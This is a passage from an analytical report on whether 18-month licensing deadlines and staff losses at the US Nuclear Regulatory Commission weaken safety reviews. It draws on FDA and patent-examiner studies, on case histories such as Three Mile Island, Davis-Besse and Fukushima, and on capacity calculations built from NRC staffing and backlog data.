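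*Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) gives the idea more support by looking at periods when regulators seem to hurry even without a formal deadline. In the United States, 15 percent of drug approvals came in December, about twice the share of an average month. Similar surges occurred in Europe and Asia. Drugs approved in December later had about 20 percent more reports of harmful effects than other drugs approved for the same disease in the same year, and the excess was larger in years with a bigger December rush.

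The December drugs were no more novel than the rest, which suggests that regulators weren't leaving difficult drugs until the end of the year. The economists also found no extra harm from American drugs whose normal deadline fell in December, regardless of when the FDA approved them. This makes haste a better explanation than the drugs themselves. Reports of side effects are a crude measure, though, because a popular drug generates more of them. The American result held when the economists accounted for sales and use, but it was only marginally significant in their main analysis.

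These results complicate the arguments of both sides in the nuclear dispute, because they suggest that hurried reviewers make worse decisions and that reviewers hurry even without an order from Congress or the president. Abolishing a deadline would not remove the problem. Cohen and colleagues estimated that the December rush caused at least 1,400 deaths a year, but they could not measure how many patients benefited from getting the drugs earlier. Carpenter favored more flexible deadlines and steady growth in the FDA's resources, according to the Harvard News Office (2008).

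### Patent examiners with less time

The evidence on patents comes from far more decisions. Frakes and Wasserman (2014) used 1.4 million applications to follow American patent examiners through their careers in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications*, which was published in a journal in 2017. The Patent Office gives examiners less time per application each time they move up a pay grade. For artificial intelligence applications, examiners had 45.1 hours at the lowest grade studied and 23.4 at the highest.

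Supervisors mostly assign applications at random within a technical field, so promoted examiners don't simply get easier ones. Frakes and Wasserman compared each examiner with the same person before promotion, so they didn't confuse the effect of having less time with differences in personality. Not all examiners were promoted at the same point in their careers, which helped the researchers separate the effect of having less time from that of gaining experience.

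Cutting an examiner's time roughly in half raised the share of applications granted by 9 to 19 percentage points. If every examiner had as much time as those at the lowest grade studied, the overall share would fall by about 14 points.

Patent examiners with less time searched less for earlier inventions. They also rejected fewer applications as obvious, a ground that takes especially long to establish because the examiner has to combine several earlier documents. The additional patents they granted seem to have been weaker, since owners renewed them less often and later patents cited them less.

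The two highest promotions also let examiners sign off on more of their work alone, so looser supervision could explain part of the effect of those promotions. The lower promotions did not change supervision. A larger uncertainty is whether the additional patents were mistakes, because Frakes and Wasserman assume that examiners with enough time usually decide correctly, and renewals and citations are only indirect signs of quality.

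### How far the evidence carries over to reactors

The patent study is the clearest evidence that less time can lead to more approvals, but patent law makes this result more likely. An examiner who can't give a reason to reject an application must grant it. A reactor applicant, however, has to demonstrate safety, so an NRC reviewer who runs out of time should have no basis for approval. Also, one examiner usually handles a patent application, in an average of 19 hours, while a reactor review involves a large team, its managers and the ACRS. The increase of 9 to 19 points therefore can't be used to estimate how many more reactors the NRC would approve.

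Patent examiners cut back on the comparison that required them to put several documents together, and reactor reviewers facing a deadline may also drop that kind of check first. They could then miss problems that appear only when someone considers two systems at once, such as the way water flow and boron interacted in NuScale's design. Even if 20 specialists each finish their own part on time, they can still miss a problem that involves more than one part.

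The FDA studies are closer in subject, since the FDA, like the nuclear regulator, decides whether a product is safe enough. But patients can start taking a drug soon after approval, while a reactor with a construction permit still needs years of building and a second license before it can run. A flaw that reviewers miss at the permit stage endangers nobody until the plant has fuel, and other reviewers may catch it by then. A rushed construction permit should therefore do less harm than an equally rushed drug approval.

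The second review is a weaker safeguard than it looks, because by then the company may have spent billions of dollars on a design that would be expensive to change. Inspectors mostly check that the company built what the NRC approved, so a plant built exactly to a flawed design can pass every inspection.

Some regulators also learn about their mistakes much faster than others. Thousands of patients may take a new drug in its first year, and doctors report what goes wrong, so the FDA could find out within a few years that it had approved a bad drug and withdraw it. Serious reactor accidents are too rare for the NRC to discover its mistakes this way.

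FDA managers faced a stronger financial threat than the NRC's fee caps, since they stood to lose tens of millions of dollars for staff if they kept missing deadlines. But the FDA's fees also helped pay for more people. Its drug center grew from 1,041 employees in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005, whereas the NRC faces its deadlines with fewer people than before.

A deadline does not change how reviewers work if it allows more time than they need. The NRC reviewed Hermes 2 in ten months, so an 18-month limit would not have hurried its reviewers. The limit is more likely to hurry them when the design is new and the plant is large.

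The corrected drug figures at least give a less arbitrary number for the earlier comparison between a year's delay and a weaker review. That example assumed that a weaker review made a large release ten times as likely, which cost 5.4 expected lives over 60 years. If the factor is three, as for problem drugs near a deadline, the cost is

(3*f* − *f*) × 60 × *D* = 120*fD*,

or 1.2 lives for the same reactor. This favors speed, but it treats a drug warning as if it were equivalent to a reactor accident, and the factor of three is itself in dispute.

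The drug evidence applies best to a combined license for a new design. The NRC makes its main safety judgment on that license only once, in the same 18 months it has for a construction permit alone. For a developer using the two-step route, the evidence is more relevant to the operating license review, when the staff can no longer leave a question for the next application.

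## Nuclear cases in which schedule or cost pressure bent judgment

The drug and patent studies compare large numbers of decisions but explain little about how a nuclear regulator comes to tolerate a known hazard. Official inquiries into nuclear failures explain more, because investigators can read internal memos and question the people who wrote them. In most of the cases below, acting on a warning would have delayed a company's work or cost it money. At Millstone in Connecticut, pressure on the NRC to be stricter also distorted its judgment.

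### Fermi 1

The Atomic Energy Commission had to promote civilian nuclear power as well as regulate it. In 1955, one of its commissioners warned that the new industry might be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation". The next year, the agency considered Fermi 1, the reactor near Detroit whose fuel later partly melted. Fermi 1 was a fast breeder, a new type of reactor that makes more fuel than it uses, and it was cooled by liquid sodium instead of water.

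According to Longstreth and colleagues, the agency's chairman told Congress that he had already promised to attend the groundbreaking, although his staff had not finished the review needed to authorize construction. The agency then granted the permit despite the ACRS's warning that it had too little information.

The Supreme Court upheld the two-step licensing route in a 1961 case about Fermi 1. The plant's owners also ran the reactor at low power for several years before raising it to full power. When some of the fuel then melted, the accident did not seriously test the plant's other layers of protection.

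The case is good evidence that the agency's chairman had made up his mind early, but weak evidence that this led to the accident. The fuel melted ten years after the permit, and Longstreth and colleagues do not trace the fault to anything the ACRS had asked about.

### Three Mile Island

In 1974, Congress gave the promotion of nuclear power to another agency and left safety to the new NRC. In March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted.

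President Jimmy Carter appointed both supporters and opponents of nuclear power to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, led by Dartmouth College president John Kemeny. The commission concluded that the NRC was "so preoccupied with the licensing of plants" that it had not put safety first. It described several habits that let the NRC issue a license without settling a safety question.

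One practice was for regulatory staff to call a problem "generic", meaning that it affected many plants. They could then license each plant and leave the problem for later, sometimes for years. In 1976, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards recommended further study of possible accidents, including unlikely ones, before the reactor at Three Mile Island went into commercial service. The staff classed this as a generic issue and issued the operating license two years later without resolving it.

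The NRC also divided equipment into "safety-related" and non-safety-related items, and it did not have to review the second kind. The valve that stuck open was classed as non-safety-related because a second valve behind it could block the flow, and the second valve was classed the same way because the first was in front of it.

Applicants had to analyze accidents in which one component failed, but not accidents in which two failed independently, as happened at Three Mile Island. No office at the NRC was responsible for checking how a plant's major systems affected one another. The NRC was neglecting that kind of check even without a deadline, though a deadline might encourage reviewers to skip it.

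The agency had also received a warning about the operators' mistake. In September 1977, operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had interrupted emergency cooling during a similar incident. The NRC listed the incident under "valve malfunction" in its published account and did not mention what the operators had done. An NRC inspector raised the problem in 1978 but made no progress for about five months. He then went directly to two of the commissioners, who took him seriously, but they met only a week before the accident.

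It is harder to say how much the focus on licensing contributed to the accident. The NRC's inspection office argued that the accident would not have happened if the operators had followed their procedures. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island answered that the operators did not realize for more than two hours that the reactor was losing coolant, and that the procedures were misleading anyway. GAO's *Three Mile Island* (1980), a review of eight investigations, reported that most investigators blamed a combination of equipment faults, poor designs, poor training and inadequate procedures. The NRC had known about many of these weaknesses but considered most of them unimportant, given its approach to licensing and reactor design.

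None of this shows that the NRC worked too fast. The staff had two years between the ACRS's advice and the operating license, more than the 18 months the NRC now allows for an entire operating license review. Another year would not have helped much if the staff had kept treating the question as someone else's responsibility.

The commission's comments on money are more relevant to the present dispute. By the operating license stage, an owner had spent or committed hundreds of millions of dollars, and the commission thought this could make the NRC reluctant to order major changes. It gave no example from an operating license review. It did criticize the NRC for sparing operating plants stricter emergency planning because of its cost, which a congressional committee had found insignificant.

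### Millstone

After Three Mile Island, the NRC became much stricter with operating plants, and in 1987 it issued eight times as many fines as in 1978. Utilities complained that inspectors demanded things the rules did not require. In a 1994 study that several utilities paid for, 41 percent of the plant employees surveyed reported that the NRC had retaliated when they did not comply with its requests. The utilities had an interest in that result, but a year later the NRC's own inspector general found a related problem, that inspectors had no clear idea how to concentrate on the issues that mattered most for safety, as they were supposed to.

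A public controversy then arose over Millstone, where the owner had been refueling a reactor in ways that did not match its license. The NRC responded by enforcing every requirement strictly. Longstreth and colleagues recount that in 1997 the inspector general faulted this response for drawing attention to matters of low safety significance. That same year, the GAO made the opposite complaint, that the NRC failed to make companies fix safety deficiencies and tolerated declining performance at some plants.

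Both criticisms can be correct. Inspectors have limited time, so the more they spend writing up small violations, the less they have to follow up on large ones. This is the reformers' best historical example, because it shows that more enforcement does not necessarily give more assurance. But the inspector general said that attention went to the wrong things, not that anybody had missed a serious hazard as a result. He also wondered why the NRC's alternative, risk-based rules, had so far neither lowered costs nor improved safety.

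Discontent with this style of enforcement helped bring about the oversight reform of 2000. Around the same time, the NRC made it an official goal to reduce "unnecessary regulatory burden."

### Davis-Besse

The reactor vessel at Davis-Besse has a steel lid about six inches thick. Sixty-nine tubes, called nozzles, pass through it and guide the control rods, which can stop the nuclear reaction. The cooling water contains boric acid, which corrodes ordinary steel, so the inside of the lid has a thin lining of stainless steel. In early 2001, inspections at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found cracks running around some of the nozzles. If such a crack went all the way around a nozzle, the pressure could shoot the nozzle out of the lid, and cooling water would escape through the hole.

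In August 2001, the NRC asked the 12 most vulnerable plants to inspect their nozzles by December 31 or explain why they could safely wait. The inspection requires a shutdown. The NRC's inspector general (2002), in *NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel Head*, found that the date had no scientific basis. The staff had chosen it to give companies five months to plan and to compete for the few inspection crews. Ten plants complied or agreed to. The NRC gave an eleventh, D.C. Cook in Michigan, 19 extra days because the plant had already been shut down for part of the year. Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait until the plant's next refueling, at the end of March 2002.

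The NRC staff had good reasons to refuse. Davis-Besse was one of seven reactors of its kind built by the same manufacturer, and the other six all had cracks. By mid-November, the staff had drafted an order to shut the plant down by December 31. The head of the NRC's reactor office wrote in a cover memo that the agency could not assure adequate protection without the inspections. The agency's lawyers did not object, and the draft went to the commissioners on November 21.

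Eight days later, the NRC dropped the order. Aides to the commissioners had asked why the plant would be more dangerous on January 5 than on December 31, and the staff could not give a convincing answer. On November 27, an NRC manager called FirstEnergy's president to ask what the company could do to avoid the order. FirstEnergy had sent a list by that afternoon. The next day, it formally offered to shut down by February 16, lower the reactor's cooling water from 605 to 598 degrees Fahrenheit, and have an operator ready to respond to an accident. The NRC thought this operator would have no other duties, but FirstEnergy had not planned to free the operator from other work.

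On November 28, 12 to 16 NRC staff and managers met to discuss the offer. Three voted for the shutdown order. The manager in charge then asked a narrower question, whether a nozzle was likely to come loose or anything else serious to happen before February 16. Everyone agreed that this was unlikely, and the next day the head of the reactor office accepted the offer. The NRC kept no record of who attended or what they said, and it did not put its reasons for accepting the offer in writing until a year later.

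One of the three was Steven Long, a risk analyst. In *Clarification of the Extent of My Dissent with the Agency's Decision*, Long (2003) told the commissioners that managers had outnumbered technical reviewers at the meeting, and that in the first vote the reviewers had favored the order and the managers had opposed it. The agency described the second vote as agreement that there was no significant safety concern, but Long had agreed only that a nozzle would probably stay in place for seven more weeks.

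### The dispute over the NRC's motives

The inspector general concluded that the NRC allowed the delay in large part to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. The head of the reactor office had said that the agency should consider a company's "business case" as long as safety was maintained. The inspector general also found that the staff had, in effect, demanded proof of a leak before ordering a shutdown, although the law let them act whenever they lacked reasonable assurance of safety. The only way to prove a leak was to shut the plant down and look. FirstEnergy's president said he would have shut it down without an order if the NRC had called and told him it was necessary.

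The five commissioners rejected four of the inspector general's five findings and accepted part of the other. In *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*, their chairman, Meserve (2003), replied that the NRC had always allowed plants to justify a later date, and that the staff would have issued the order if FirstEnergy had failed to do so. The cracks were also no worse than the staff had predicted. He admitted that the staff should have documented the decision sooner.

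GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) reports finding no records to support or refute the financial motive. Meserve had a fair point that critics were judging the staff with knowledge the staff didn't have at the time. But the NRC created the gap in the records, so it has little ground to object when outsiders suspect a financial motive.

### What the risk estimate showed

The NRC's own risk estimate was too high to justify the delay under the agency's guidance. The staff put the chance that a nozzle would fail and cause a loss of coolant at 1 in 50 a year. FirstEnergy put the chance that such an accident would damage the core at about 1 in 370. Together these give

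1/50 × 1/370 = 1/18,500 a year.

The NRC normally rejects a license change that raises core damage frequency by more than 1 in 100,000 a year, so this increase was more than five times the limit. For the seven weeks, the agency calculated an increase of 1 in 200,000, ten times the level its guidance suggests for relaxing a plant's operating rules. That figure seems low, since 47 days at the yearly rate comes to about 1 in 140,000. NRC officials told GAO that the situation was temporary and that they had sometimes accepted much higher risks at other plants.

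Even if the numbers were right, Long thought the calculation was illogical because the same danger had existed during the 150 days between the NRC's request and December 31. In Long's view, the limit could not justify those 150 days, so it could not justify another 47.

He also showed how loose the implied standard was. The NRC was not forcing plants to make changes when their core damage frequency was somewhat above 1 in 10,000 a year. There were 69 reactors of this general type. If two of them lost a nozzle every year, the average increase in core damage frequency, using FirstEnergy's figure, would be

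2/69 × 1/370 ≈ 1/12,800,

which is still below 1 in 10,000. The NRC's regulations, by contrast, require an extremely low probability of any such break.

### The hole in the lid

FirstEnergy shut the plant down on February 16 and found the cracks the staff had expected. Workers then found the corrosion cavity, which covered about 30 square inches and reached down to the stainless steel lining. The lining was less than half an inch thick and was not designed to hold back the pressure, and it had started to bulge and crack. If it had burst and the backup systems had also failed, the core would probably have melted.

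The risk estimate had not accounted for this because it considered only cracks. FirstEnergy's analysis also covered only 65 of the 69 nozzles and, according to Long, left out the one with a crack running around it and the two with corrosion beside them.

The seven-week delay probably mattered less than its fame suggests. The corrosion had gone on for years, and a shutdown on December 31 would have ended the danger only 47 days sooner. FirstEnergy had wanted to run the plant for six more weeks after February 16, and it found the cavity through inspections the NRC had requested.

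The more serious failure was that the NRC had overlooked the corrosion for so long. During refueling in 2000, its inspector at the plant saw rust and boric acid on the lid. Inspectors also knew that boric acid was clogging air monitors, but they did not understand what this meant. The agency considered FirstEnergy a good performer, so it inspected the plant less. In 2000, it dropped its procedure for inspecting how plants controlled boric acid corrosion, because inspectors had rarely found time to use it. FirstEnergy had put off a modification that would have made the lid easier to inspect for over a decade, mainly because of the cost.

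GAO's consultants thought the NRC should have anticipated the corrosion, since French plants had already had similar problems. The NRC knew about those problems. In 1994 its staff had concluded that a leaking nozzle could corrode the lid, but that the corrosion would take at least six to nine years to become dangerous, so they did not treat it as urgent.

### Fukushima

On March 11, 2011, a tsunami about 14 meters high flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan and knocked out power to its cooling systems. Three reactors melted down. The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had officially planned for a wave of about 6 meters. In 2008, its engineers used a government earthquake forecast to calculate a possible height of 15.7 meters. Managers asked an engineering society to study the method further instead of building new defenses. TEPCO told the regulator about the figure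 on March 7, 2011, four days before the tsunami.

Japan's parliament appointed an independent commission led by Kiyoshi Kurokawa, a physician and former president of the Science Council of Japan. In 2012 the commission called the Fukushima accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. It found that the regulators and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cause a total loss of power. The regulators did not make TEPCO fix the problem. The main nuclear safety agency belonged to the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. The United States had abandoned a similar arrangement in 1974.

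TEPCO was also supposed to finish a review of the plant's earthquake safety by 2009, but it internally postponed the deadline to 2016. The commission concluded that TEPCO feared new requirements would interrupt reactor operations and weaken its position in lawsuits.

At Fukushima, unlike at Davis-Besse, the hazard that regulators knew about caused the accident. It is less certain that they could have prevented it. In 2022, Japan's Supreme Court ruled that the government did not owe damages to evacuees, because a seawall built to the 2008 estimate would probably not have kept out such a large tsunami. The one judge who dissented seems right that the government could also have required watertight protection for important equipment.

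### What selected cases can prove

People study these cases because something went wrong, so they are a poor guide to how often pressure leads to bad decisions. Suppose 90 percent of all regulatory decisions involve strong cost or time pressure, and this pressure never causes harm. The chance of finding it in all four of the cases with an accident or near miss would still be 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent. If only 20 percent of decisions involved such pressure, the chance would be about 0.2 percent, and the pattern would be much harder to dismiss as coincidence.

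Nobody has counted how often regulators faced the same pressure and decided well. NRC officials told GAO that they used the process behind the Davis-Besse decision for about 1,500 licensing decisions a year. D.C. Cook also ran past December 31, 2001 with NRC's permission, but its case did not become famous. Investigators who know the outcome also tend to focus on the warnings that came true.

The cases still show that a regulator can state in writing that it can't assure adequate protection and then, eight days later, let the plant keep running without a written analysis. The legal standard alone therefore does not guarantee that the agency will resist pressure.

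The connection to the 18-month limit is looser. Only Fermi 1 and part of the Three Mile Island case concern license reviews. At Davis-Besse and Fukushima, regulators had to decide whether to make the owner of a running plant spend money, and in both cases they let a date for safety work slip rather than rushing to meet a deadline of their own. The closest parallel in licensing is an operating license for a finished plant, because refusing one costs the owner about as much as shutting down a running plant. A construction permit puts less money at stake, so there should be less pressure to approve a doubtful design.

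The dispute over December 31 also shows a weakness of fixed dates. The staff had picked a reasonable date for practical reasons, but it did not hold once someone asked what was special about it. A reviewer who needs a nineteenth month could ask the same question about the 18-month limit.

### Warning signs and reforms

Several warning signs appear in more than one case, and most of them led to some kind of reform.

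| Warning sign | Where it appeared | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator also has a stake in promoting the industry | Fermi 1, Fukushima | The United States separated the two roles in 1974, Japan in 2012 |
| Staff postpone a known problem with no firm date for solving it | Three Mile Island, Fukushima | Japan made existing plants meet new safety standards before they could restart |
| Warnings from other plants do not reach the right people | Three Mile Island, Davis-Besse | The NRC set up an office to study operating experience after Three Mile Island, then closed it in 1999 |
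| Inspectors rely too much on the company's own account | Three Mile Island, Davis-Besse | The NRC stationed two inspectors at every plant after Three Mile Island and improved their training after Davis-Besse |
| Staff want proof of danger before they act | Davis-Besse | GAO asked for written guidance on shutdowns, and the NRC refused |
| Nobody records why the agency changed its mind | Davis-Besse | Meserve ordered the staff not to let it happen again |
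| Small violations take attention away from large ones | Millstone | The NRC began rating violations by risk in 2000 |

In 1978, the GAO criticized the NRC for having no systematic way to learn from incidents at running plants, and the agency had not fixed this when the accident at Three Mile Island happened. The NRC then created an office to review operating experience, but closed it 20 years later to become more efficient and divided its work among other offices. After the Davis-Besse corrosion was discovered, the GAO listed the NRC's weak review of operating experience among the reasons the agency had missed it, and thought the closure might have made the problem worse.

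The NRC was quicker to fix the technical problem at Davis-Besse than to change how it made decisions. It soon required more thorough inspections of reactor lids. By March 2004, it had carried out 21 of the 51 recommendations it had accepted from its own task force. It rejected the GAO's proposal for a better way to detect early signs of declining safety, saying this would involve the agency in managing the plants. It also said it already had enough guidance for deciding when to shut down a plant, although the staff had used guidance written for license changes because nothing more suitable existed.

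Written guidance might have helped in 2001, because the staff had little experience with ordering shutdowns. In its first 28 years, the NRC had ordered only one running plant to shut down. That was Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania in 1987, where control room workers had been sleeping on duty.

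## Whether the regulator has enough qualified staff

The NRC has to meet its new deadlines with fewer people than it had when Trump signed the order. Whether it still has enough depends on how many hours qualified reviewers can work and how many hours the applications require. The agency publishes most of the data needed to compare these totals, but much less about individual specialties, where a shortage is likely to appear first.

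### How many people have left

In fiscal 2025, which ended that September, the NRC hired 117 people and lost 290. In the first nine months of fiscal 2026, through the end of the latest quarterly report in June, it hired 72 and lost 357. It expected to average the equivalent of 2,453 full-time employees over the fiscal year, down 13 percent from 2,814.

The hiring and departure figures for fiscal 2025 and 2026 are not quite comparable, because the NRC counted only permanent employees in the first year and added temporary ones in the second. This change probably explains part of the rise in departures and may also inflate the hiring figure. About 50 student interns arrived in the spring quarter, when the agency reported 55 hires. If the new count includes them, as its definition suggests, the NRC hired only about 22 other people in nine months.

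The NRC's *Briefing on Human Capital and Equal Employment Opportunity* (2026) counts only permanent staff. It reports that 510 employees left and 59 joined between January 1, 2025 and April 19, 2026, excluding the inspector general's office. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance estimates that the NRC had roughly 2,800 employees at the start of that period, so about 18 percent left in 16 months.

By the spring, staffing had also fallen below the annual average. From late March to late June, staff worked at a rate equal to about 2,330 full-time equivalents a year. To reach its projection, the NRC would have needed more than 100 extra people over the summer. But the worst of the departures may be over, since 173 people left between January and March and 68 left between April and June.

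The NRC has the money to hire more staff. Congress funded 2,802 full-time equivalents for fiscal 2026, about 350 more than the agency expected to use. A federal hiring freeze, which the government lifted for the NRC only in January 2026, explains at least part of the shortfall. The agency hired 12 people between April and September 2025.

### Which people have left

About two-thirds of the 510 departures were retirements. Another 112 came through the deferred resignation program, which let federal employees stop working but stay on the payroll for some months. Jennifer Golder, the NRC's head of personnel, told the commissioners that a wave of senior leaders had retired or gone to industry, leaving a "knowledge vacuum". Supervisors received toolkits for recording what departing colleagues knew, but these probably capture facts better than judgment.

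The quarterly reports break staffing down by office but not by technical specialty. Until recently the NRC would have struggled to produce a breakdown by specialty. Golder said that two years earlier the agency could not tell who across all its offices had completed a given technical qualification. It has since put the records for more than 80 qualification programs in one place.

The table compares the staffing Congress funded for fiscal 2026 with what the NRC expected to use. The first row combines the offices for reactors, materials and security with the regional inspectors, because the agency moved people between them in June.

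| Part of the NRC | Funded | Expected | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing, inspection and security | 1,668 | 1,505 | 10 percent |
| Research | 177 | 162 | 9 percent |
| Administration, finance, personnel and computing | 515 | 460 | 11 percent |
| Lawyers | 94 | 81 | 14 percent |
| Licensing judges' panel | 25 | 20 | 19 percent |
| ACRS | 24 | 18 | 24 percent |
| Inspector general | 68 | 44 | 35 percent |

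The largest staffing shortfalls are in the offices that check other people's work. A 10 percent gap among reviewers might be manageable, but the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) and the inspector general's office, which are supposed to notice if it isn't, are also short of staff. Because these offices are small, a few departures change their percentages a lot.

New recruits can't fill the gap quickly. The NRC's entry-level program lasts 18 months, the same as the limit for a reactor review. Trainees who started in July 2026 will finish around January 2028. By then, the agency should have decided every new-reactor application it had accepted before they arrived. Trainees can help with reviews, but experienced staff have to supervise them. The program gives a broad introduction to the agency's work, so a graduate may still need years of practice to become an expert in a subject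 such as the behavior of reactor fuel.

### A capacity calculation

The number of reviewers the NRC needs at one time is

reviewers = applications × hours per application ÷ (1,481 × 1.5),

where 1,481 is the direct work one employee does in a year and 1.5 is the 18-month limit in years. For one combined license at the past average of 89,261 hours, this gives 40 people.

The NRC now expects to need fewer hours. It planned $21.0 million of staff time for a combined license for four reactors proposed by Fermi America, a Texas developer with no connection to the Fermi 1 plant. At the fiscal 2025 rate of $318 an hour, that is about 66,000 hours. It planned $10.4 million for Long Mott's construction permit, or about 32,700 hours at the same rate.

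The agency had seven licensing requests for new reactors under review at the end of June 2026. It expects many more, so the last column shows a hypothetical 20.

| Hours for each application | Reviewers for one | For seven | For 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89,261 (past average for a combined license) | 40 | 281 | 804 |
| 66,000 (plan for Fermi America) | 30 | 208 | 594 |
| 32,700 (plan for Long Mott) | 15 | 103 | 294 |

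The number of available reviewers is harder to determine. In its first two weeks, the new Office of Advanced Reactors used staff time equal to about 190 full-time employees, but that figure includes managers and support staff. It can also borrow specialists from the office that handles operating plants and pay contractors for some of the analysis.

On these figures, the NRC has enough staff to review seven applications if each takes about as much work as Long Mott, but not if each takes as much as past combined licenses. It could not handle 20 applications at any of these rates without borrowing many staff. The first plant of a new type, at the old rate of roughly 270,000 hours including the design review, would occupy about 120 people by itself.

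Whether the NRC has enough qualified staff depends mainly on whether its planned review hours are realistic. The four new-reactor reviews that it finished early also took fewer hours than planned, but none was for an unfamiliar commercial plant.

The NRC could also have enough staff overall but too few in one specialty. X-energy, which designed the Long Mott reactor, asked the NRC to approve a report on the graphite in the reactor's core, and the agency planned about 1,300 hours for the review. Few people at the NRC are likely to know graphite well, because the water-cooled plants the agency regulates don't use graphite in their cores. If the NRC has three such specialists, they can do about 6,700 hours of work in 18 months, enough for five reviews of that size. If one retires, the other two can finish only three reviews. Losing one of its more than 2,000 employees would then reduce the number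 of graphite reviews the agency can complete by 40 percent.

### The backlog at existing plants

Borrowing reviewers from the operating reactor side has a cost, because requests to amend those plants' licenses are piling up.

| Quarter | Requests submitted | Requests completed | Waiting at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to September 2025 | 98 | 111 | 192 |
| October to December 2025 | 100 | 41 | 256 |
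| January to March 2026 | 145 | 124 | 278 |
| April to June 2026 | 113 | 79 | 310 |

Dividing the number of requests waiting by the number completed per quarter gives a rough estimate of how long a new request will take. That estimate rose from about five months in September 2025 to almost 12 months, the NRC's new limit for these reviews, by June 2026. The government shutdown in October and November 2025 caused much of the increase, but the backlog grew again in the spring, when there was no shutdown.

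In the spring quarter, the NRC still finished 94 percent of amendment reviews within the schedule it had given the plant. The share had dropped to 61 percent in the winter, though most of the late reviews missed their deadlines by only a few days. These figures count only completed reviews, so a growing backlog shows up in them only after a delay.

The NRC has named staffing as a cause of delay in a few cases. One amendment for a fuel facility took eight months longer than scheduled because the agency gave other licensing work priority, and the owner agreed to wait. Another was three weeks late because of the shutdown and "staff constraints". These cases are isolated, but they suggest that when the NRC is short of reviewers, work without a presidential deadline waits longer.

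### What Congress's auditors found

The hiring problem is older than the deadlines. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Nuclear Power* (2023) that the NRC had trouble hiring and keeping the staff it needed to license advanced reactors. The NRC had offered incentives for hard-to-fill positions but had never checked whether they worked. GAO recommended that it do so.

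Three years later, the recommendation was still open, according to GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), a June letter to NRC chairman Ho Nieh. The NRC had carried out none of GAO's priority recommendations in the previous year. It does not usually ignore its auditors, though, and had carried out every recommendation GAO made five years earlier.

Congress tried to help in 2024 by passing the ADVANCE Act, which let the NRC hire people directly, pay them more flexibly and award bonuses. GAO's *Nuclear Power*, a follow-up from September 2026, reports that in two years the agency had used only the bonuses, giving 18 employees a total of $335,000. The NRC had told senators in 2025 that it had made 27 direct hires since the previous October, but it may have made those hires under older powers that other federal agencies also have.

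NRC officials told GAO they had held back on using the new powers mainly because they were busy with the reorganization and first wanted to finish a planning tool that would show which skills the agency lacked. They had postponed the tool several times and now expected it by the end of 2026. Finding out which specialists are missing before offering higher pay is sensible, but the agency was meanwhile losing experienced people. Most of those GAO interviewed, including NRC officials, weren't sure the new powers would be enough, because nuclear companies compete for the same people.

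### The commissioners' disagreement

At a Senate budget hearing on May 13, 2026, Commissioner Bradley Crowell called the loss of staff "an unsustainable dynamic" and warned of burnout, according to FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism*. He said the agency had lost its most experienced people and that "they'll be replaced by interns and fellows". Nieh told the senators that any reactor with an NRC license would have had a rigorous review, with no rubber-stamping and no skipped steps.

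Crowell was largely talking about the people available to do the work, while Nieh was talking about the standard the work has to meet. An agency can hold to its standard for some time while overworking its staff. Nieh doesn't seem to deny a staffing problem, since he had told an NRC meeting a week earlier that the agency was increasing its efforts to recruit and retain people. Bloomberg Law's *US Nuclear Regulators Show Concern Over Staffing Impacts on Work* (2026) reports that members of the commission, not only Crowell, told the senators they were worried about the reductions.

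Crowell's numbers match the staff's. His remark about interns is a little unfair, because by late April the NRC had selected another 56 permanent employees, including returning former staff as well as trainees.

The hearing concerned a White House budget that would cut the NRC's staffing by 196 full-time equivalents, or 7 percent, in fiscal 2027. The budget would still fund about 2,600, more than the agency has now, so the cut would eliminate vacant positions before filled ones. But it would limit how far the NRC could rebuild its staff.

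### The case for a smaller staff

Supporters of the changes can answer that the NRC needs fewer people if each review takes less work. With 13 percent fewer staff and a steady workload, the agency would have to cut the hours it spends on each task by 13 percent. That is achievable, because the hours for most types of routine request had already fallen by 11 to 52 percent before the order. But plants submitted 30 percent more amendment requests in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months. If all the agency's work grew that much, it would have to cut the hours per task by 33 percent.

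The NRC hopes to get part of the saving from a reorganization that took effect on June 15, 2026, and is meant to reduce layers of management and speed up decisions. It grouped the agency's work into new reactors, operating reactors, and nuclear materials and waste. It also merged eight offices, including the four regional offices, into others and created a new office under a chief reactor inspector. Trump's order required a reorganization, though Golder said the agency was already planning one because of the ADVANCE Act.

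Support services take up about a third of the NRC's budget, so the agency could afford more reviewers if it ran those services with fewer people. By June, the departures had not shifted the balance of staff toward reviewing, since the shortfall was about the same in the support offices as in the reviewing offices. People retired when it suited them, largely regardless of whether their office could spare them.

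New rules should save more time than reorganizing the agency. In May 2026 the NRC proposed separate licensing rules for microreactors and other reactors with similarly low risks, so that it could approve many of them quickly. A small staff could handle many applications if most were for copies of a design it had already examined. Nieh also wants to reuse test results from the Energy Department and the military. He told the senators that if the Energy Department has tested a fuel, the NRC will check the data against its requirements without repeating the experiments. That would save effort, but FedScoop reports that he gave no direct answer when senators asked how the agency would judge whether the data were valid. The NRC would still need staff who know enough about fuel testing to recognize a bad experiment.

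Some of the savings are real but small. Staff can now skip a refresher course by passing its exam. They did so nearly 7,000 times in a year, saving half an hour on average, which adds up to a year's work for between two and three people.

Even if supporters are right about the long run, the timing is a problem. Most of the departures came in 2025 and early 2026, but the new organization dates from June 2026, and many of the new rules won't be final until 2027. Until then, a smaller staff has to review applications, write the new rules and learn new procedures at the same time.

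### AI tools in reviews

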